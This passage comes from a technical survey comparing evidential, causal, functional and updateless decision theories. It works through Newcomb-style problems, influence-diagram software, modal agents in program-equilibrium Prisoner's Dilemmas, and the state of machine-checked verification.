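| One-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 |
| Two-box | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 | 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000 |

Evidential theory one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Causal theory two-boxes at every accuracy, because two-boxing adds $1,000 whatever probability the agent gives to a full box. An agent that gives a full box a 50% probability expects $501,000 from two-boxing, but if the predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers, they average $11,000. In one hand calculation, Everitt and colleagues give $500,500 instead of $501,000, an error that doesn't change the decision.

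The second problem favours causal theory. Half of a population has a parasite that lowers utility by 10 units and makes people want to pet cats. Petting a kitten adds 1 unit, and 80% of infected people do it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Under evidential theory, petting has an expected utility of −7 and not petting −2, so an agent doesn't pet the kitten. Under causal theory, the values are −4 and −5, so an agent pets it.

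Everitt and colleagues count one-boxing and petting as the winning moves, so each theory loses once. Philosophers disagree about one-boxing. In a 2009 survey they cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. The code does not produce the verdicts on which moves win. Both problems have the same causal graph, in which a hidden state influences the action and the result. The input does not include the fact that a change in how people decide would change the prediction but not the parasite.

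### Choices in sequence

When an agent acts several times, evidential decision theory can be extended in two ways, treating either only the next action or the agent's whole future policy as evidence. Causal decision theory has a single extension, because it never treats the agent's action as evidence about the hidden state.

In a longer version of the parasite problem, the agent can first pay 4 units for a doctor who removes any parasite. If the agent considers only its next action, it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. If it considers its whole policy, it treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one as evidence that it is healthy. It then values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and does so.

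In two variants of Newcomb's problem, agents try to control their later choices. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent signs because it values signing and one-boxing at $700,000, and its best plan without the contract at $501,000. An evidential agent declines because it expects $990,000 without the contract. In the second variant, the agent may look inside the closed box for free before choosing. An evidential agent refuses because it would two-box after seeing the contents.

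The method works backward from the last choice, finding the best action after every possible history. With two actions and seven possible observations, there are up to 14 histories of one step and about 290 billion of ten steps.

Causal decision theory's answer also depends on how the modeller represents uncertainty. A modeller can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and into the chance of each result without changing any probability the agent could observe. This doesn't change the answer of either evidential version, but it can change the causal one. If only one hidden state remains, causal decision theory agrees with the evidential version that considers only the next action, and so one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues call it an open question how to decide what belongs in the hidden state.

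### Influence-diagram software

An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes represent chance events, decisions and utilities. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that solves such diagrams.

1. The user lists the arrows and marks the decision and utility nodes.
2. The user gives the possible actions for each decision, and a probability distribution or function for every other node.
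3. The command `solve` finds the decision rule with the highest expected utility. A decision rule gives an action for each combination of values the agent can observe.
4. The command `expected_utility` evaluates a rule. It can condition on known values, called a context, or fix a variable from outside, called an intervention.

In one example, a university's model predicts an applicant's grade and scores 1 if it is right. The solver returns "predict high if the application is good, and low otherwise", with an expected utility of 1.

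PyCID has no setting for the decision theory, so the user's graph determines which theory the answer follows. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the user can draw an arrow from the decision to the prediction. The arrow cannot be causal, because the prediction comes first, but PyCID also accepts diagrams whose arrows represent only statistical dependence. The best rule with this arrow is to one-box, for an expected $990,000, but if the user leaves the arrow out, the prediction has a fixed probability and the best rule is to two-box.

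A user could also get both answers from one graph by treating the decision as a chance node that shares a cause with the prediction. Conditioning on one-boxing would give its evidential value, and setting the decision to one-boxing by intervention would give its causal value.

The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page lists further functions, including a search for Nash equilibria in diagrams with several agents. PyCID has unit tests, but these do not prove that its code is correct. pyAgrum's documentation page *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* describes another solver that maximizes expected utility.

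### Updateless theories as graphs

To include updateless theories, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, gave each variable a second node, its mechanism, which sets the variable's probability distribution. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. Each theory then corresponds to one calculation on the graph:

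- Evidential theory conditions on the action and on what the agent has observed.
- Causal theory intervenes on the action and conditions on what the agent has observed.
- Updateless versions condition or intervene on the decision rule instead, and do not condition on observations.

Their comparison also includes functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent following this theory chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor or a copy of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as an updateless theory that intervenes in a graph of logical dependence. Changing a program's output in such a graph changes the output of every copy, rather than only one as in a graph of physical causes.

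The comparison, worked out by hand, covers six decision theories on three problems. In one of these, Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees the contents of both boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in one box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. In the last problem, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program with the same source code as its own.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
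|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Causal | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Functional, conditioning on observations | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The three problems separate the six theories into only four groups. Transparent Newcomb distinguishes the updateless theories from the others. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million averages $11,000, and one that would then leave the thousand averages $990,010. One sentence in the paper states that causal decision theory one-boxes in this problem, which contradicts the paper's argument and table.

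MacDermott and colleagues point out that functional decision theory needs to know what would follow if a program's output were different everywhere at once, and nobody has a general method for finding this out. An experimenter can learn the physical effects of actions by assigning them to agents at random, but the user has to supply the arrows in the causal network that represent these other effects. In the twin problem, those arrows determine the answer. Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013) had already compared theories by giving each a causal network and working out which action it recommends.

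### A common measure of success

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, addresses how to score a theory, which the Python code left open. He adds a variable for the theory an agent follows and another for the agent's beliefs about its situation. A theory's score is the average utility in a population if someone made everybody follow it.

He proves by hand that causal theory scores at least as well as evidential theory if agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and the choice of theory affects utility only through the action. Causal theory therefore does at least as well on the parasite problem, since making people follow a different theory would not change who is infected.

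Under the same assumptions, no theory scores higher than one he calls personal decision theory, which maximizes the agent's own utility instead of a population average. If 60% of people would be happier smoking and 40% would not, then under causal theory everyone smokes and 60% are satisfied, while under personal theory everyone is satisfied. This result depends heavily on the first assumption, that followers of personal theory know exactly how each action would turn out for them.

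Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. Let Δ be how much the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when a population switches from evidential to causal decision theory. Causal decision theory scores higher exactly when Δ is below the ratio of the two prizes, here $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001.

If the predictor stays 99% accurate after the switch, Δ is 0.98 and evidential theory wins, averaging $990,000 to causal theory's $11,000. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, the switch changes no predictions and causal theory wins by $1,000. A predictor described only as "99% accurate" could fit either case.

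### Two problems called Newcomb's

Modal UDT, the proof-based updateless theory that Fallenstein and Soares programmed, also has a result on "Newcomb's problem", but its input is different.

| | 99% accurate predictor | Proof-searching predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the closed box | A probability of being full, correlated with the action | Full if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes |
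| What the agent works from | A probability distribution or causal graph | The definitions of the agent and the problem, and the axioms of PA |
| How it evaluates an action | Expected payoff | Whether it can prove that the action yields a given payoff |
| Result | Evidential theory one-boxes and causal theory two-boxes | Modal UDT with PA, testing one-boxing first, takes its default action and the box is empty |

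The predictor's accuracy is part of the input in the first problem but depends on the agent in the second. The proof-searching predictor is right about a program that simply one-boxes. It is also right about modal UDT if modal UDT's default is to two-box, but wrong if the default is to one-box.

Neither tool can take the other's problem as input. Modal UDT has no way to represent a probability such as 99%. The evidential calculator conditions on each action, so every action must have a positive probability, but the logical equations fix one action and leave the other with probability zero.

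Comparing modal UDT's $1,000 or nothing with evidential theory's $990,000 therefore doesn't show that evidential theory is better. Suppose the proof-searching predictor were given a program that runs the evidential calculation on the 99% model. The program halts and one-boxes, so PA can prove that it does, and it would collect $1,000,000. But it would be using a probability model supplied by its programmer, whereas modal UDT has to reason about the predictor's actual rule.

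In modal UDT's formalism, the closest thing to a perfectly accurate predictor is the universe program that runs the agent, and modal UDT does get the million in that case. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a similar explanation of the philosophical dispute, in which two readings of the story define two different games, each with its own best strategy.

### Why no agent is best against every opponent

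Program games give every player the same kind of input, but no program can do best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X, some opponent cooperates with everyone except X. That opponent has to recognize X's code, so this argument does not rule out a best agent when all players are modal agents, which respond only to behaviour.

No program can get the highest payoff from both TrollBot and DBot. TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Any unexploitable agent, including FairBot and PrudentBot, defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore get at most 0 from TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2. DBot, from the Lean library, cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. A program must therefore cooperate with DefectBot to get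 3 from TrollBot, but defect against DefectBot to get 3 from DBot.

The same trick works for any difference in behaviour. If modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent W, a fourth agent can be designed to cooperate when PA+n proves that its opponent takes the same action against W as X does. For large enough n, this agent cooperates with X and defects against Y.

A different difficulty arises with WaitFairBot_K, which cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. The chain of worlds shows that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough.

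1. WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does.
2. Suppose X defects against DefectBot. Then there is a world n from which X always defects against it.
3. Take K to be at least n. X's action at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot look the same, so X defects.
4. WaitFairBot_K could first cooperate at world K + 1, but only if X cooperated at world K. It therefore defects there, and at every higher world, because a false box stays false.

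A version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K but not with WaitFairBot_(K+1). CooperateBot gets 2 from every WaitFairBot but loses 1 to DefectBot. So an agent either cooperates with DefectBot and does worse there than it could, or defects against DefectBot and does worse than CooperateBot against some WaitFairBot.

Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally and suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the agents one might expect it to meet. They leave open whether a precise definition of "best" could capture this.

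### Counting only fair problems

Another response is to judge theories only on fair problems, as *Functional Decision Theory* proposes. A problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to the agent's choice, whatever reasoning led to it. TrollBot's game is unfair because two players can take the same action against TrollBot and get different payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition.

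Provable extensionality is such a definition of fairness for modal decision problems, and Fallenstein's optimality theorem for modal UDT relies on it. But it excludes many problems. CooperateBot and ContraryBot both cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against ContraryBot, because PA can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate but not that ContraryBot will. A match with FairBot is therefore unfair under this definition, and so is Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor.

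Probabilistic predictors need a similar condition. In his analysis of Newcomb's problem, Sjölander assumes that if two theories prescribe the same action, the predictor is equally likely to predict two-boxing for both. Without this assumption, a theory could score better merely because its followers were harder to predict.

Even a strict definition allows problems designed against a particular theory, like the "evil" problems for modal UDT. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs such a problem for any theory, here called XDT. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it, and nothing otherwise.

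| XDT's recommendation | XDT's payoff | Payoff for the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits either box, the opaque one is empty, so always taking the transparent one does at least as well. The contents depend on what XDT recommends, not on who is choosing, so every agent faces the same boxes. Setting up the problem requires computing XDT's output but not predicting what the agent will do.

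Skalse considers two replies, the first being that followers of XDT and of a rival theory do not face the same problem, because they know different things about their own choices. He notes that this reply would also rule out comparing agents who know their own theory on Newcomb's problem, since each could infer what is in the closed box.

The second reply is that XDT is right to take the transparent box, because if it recommended the opaque one, its followers would get nothing. But a follower of the rival theory is right to take the opaque box, so the rational choice in the same situation would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Neither reply gives a programmer a test for deciding which problems to include.

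### What has been checked

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked comparison of causal, evidential and updateless decision theory on shared problems. The closest work in proof assistants addresses other questions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in Lean. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. Causal and evidential decision theory both maximize expected utility but calculate it with different probabilities, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses about 800 lines of Lean to formalize satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough.

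The arithmetic in Newcomb's problem would be easy to check in Lean. Writing one problem statement from which a program could derive the probabilities for evidential decision theory, the graph for causal decision theory and the formulas for modal UDT is harder. A shared statement is needed because the choice of translation can decide which theory wins.

| Theory or program | Problem | Tool | How people established the result |
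|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential and causal | Newcomb, the parasite problem and sequential versions | Formulas and Python code of Everitt and colleagues | By hand and with unverified code |
| Six theories, three of them updateless | Newcomb, Transparent Newcomb, Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | Graphs of MacDermott and colleagues | By hand |
| Evidential, causal and personal | Newcomb and the smoking example | Structural equations of Sjölander | By hand |
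| Modal UDT | Newcomb with a proof-searching predictor | Fallenstein and Soares's Haskell program | With unverified code and a corrected hand proof |
| Modal UDT and rival modal theories | Provably extensional problems | Provability logic | By hand |
| Modal agents | Prisoner's Dilemma | Barasz and Herreshoff's evaluator | By hand and with unverified code |
| Nine programs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Lean library of *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* | With a proof assistant |
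| Twelve programs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Lean library of Duclaux and colleagues | With a proof assistant, except for nine undecided pairs |
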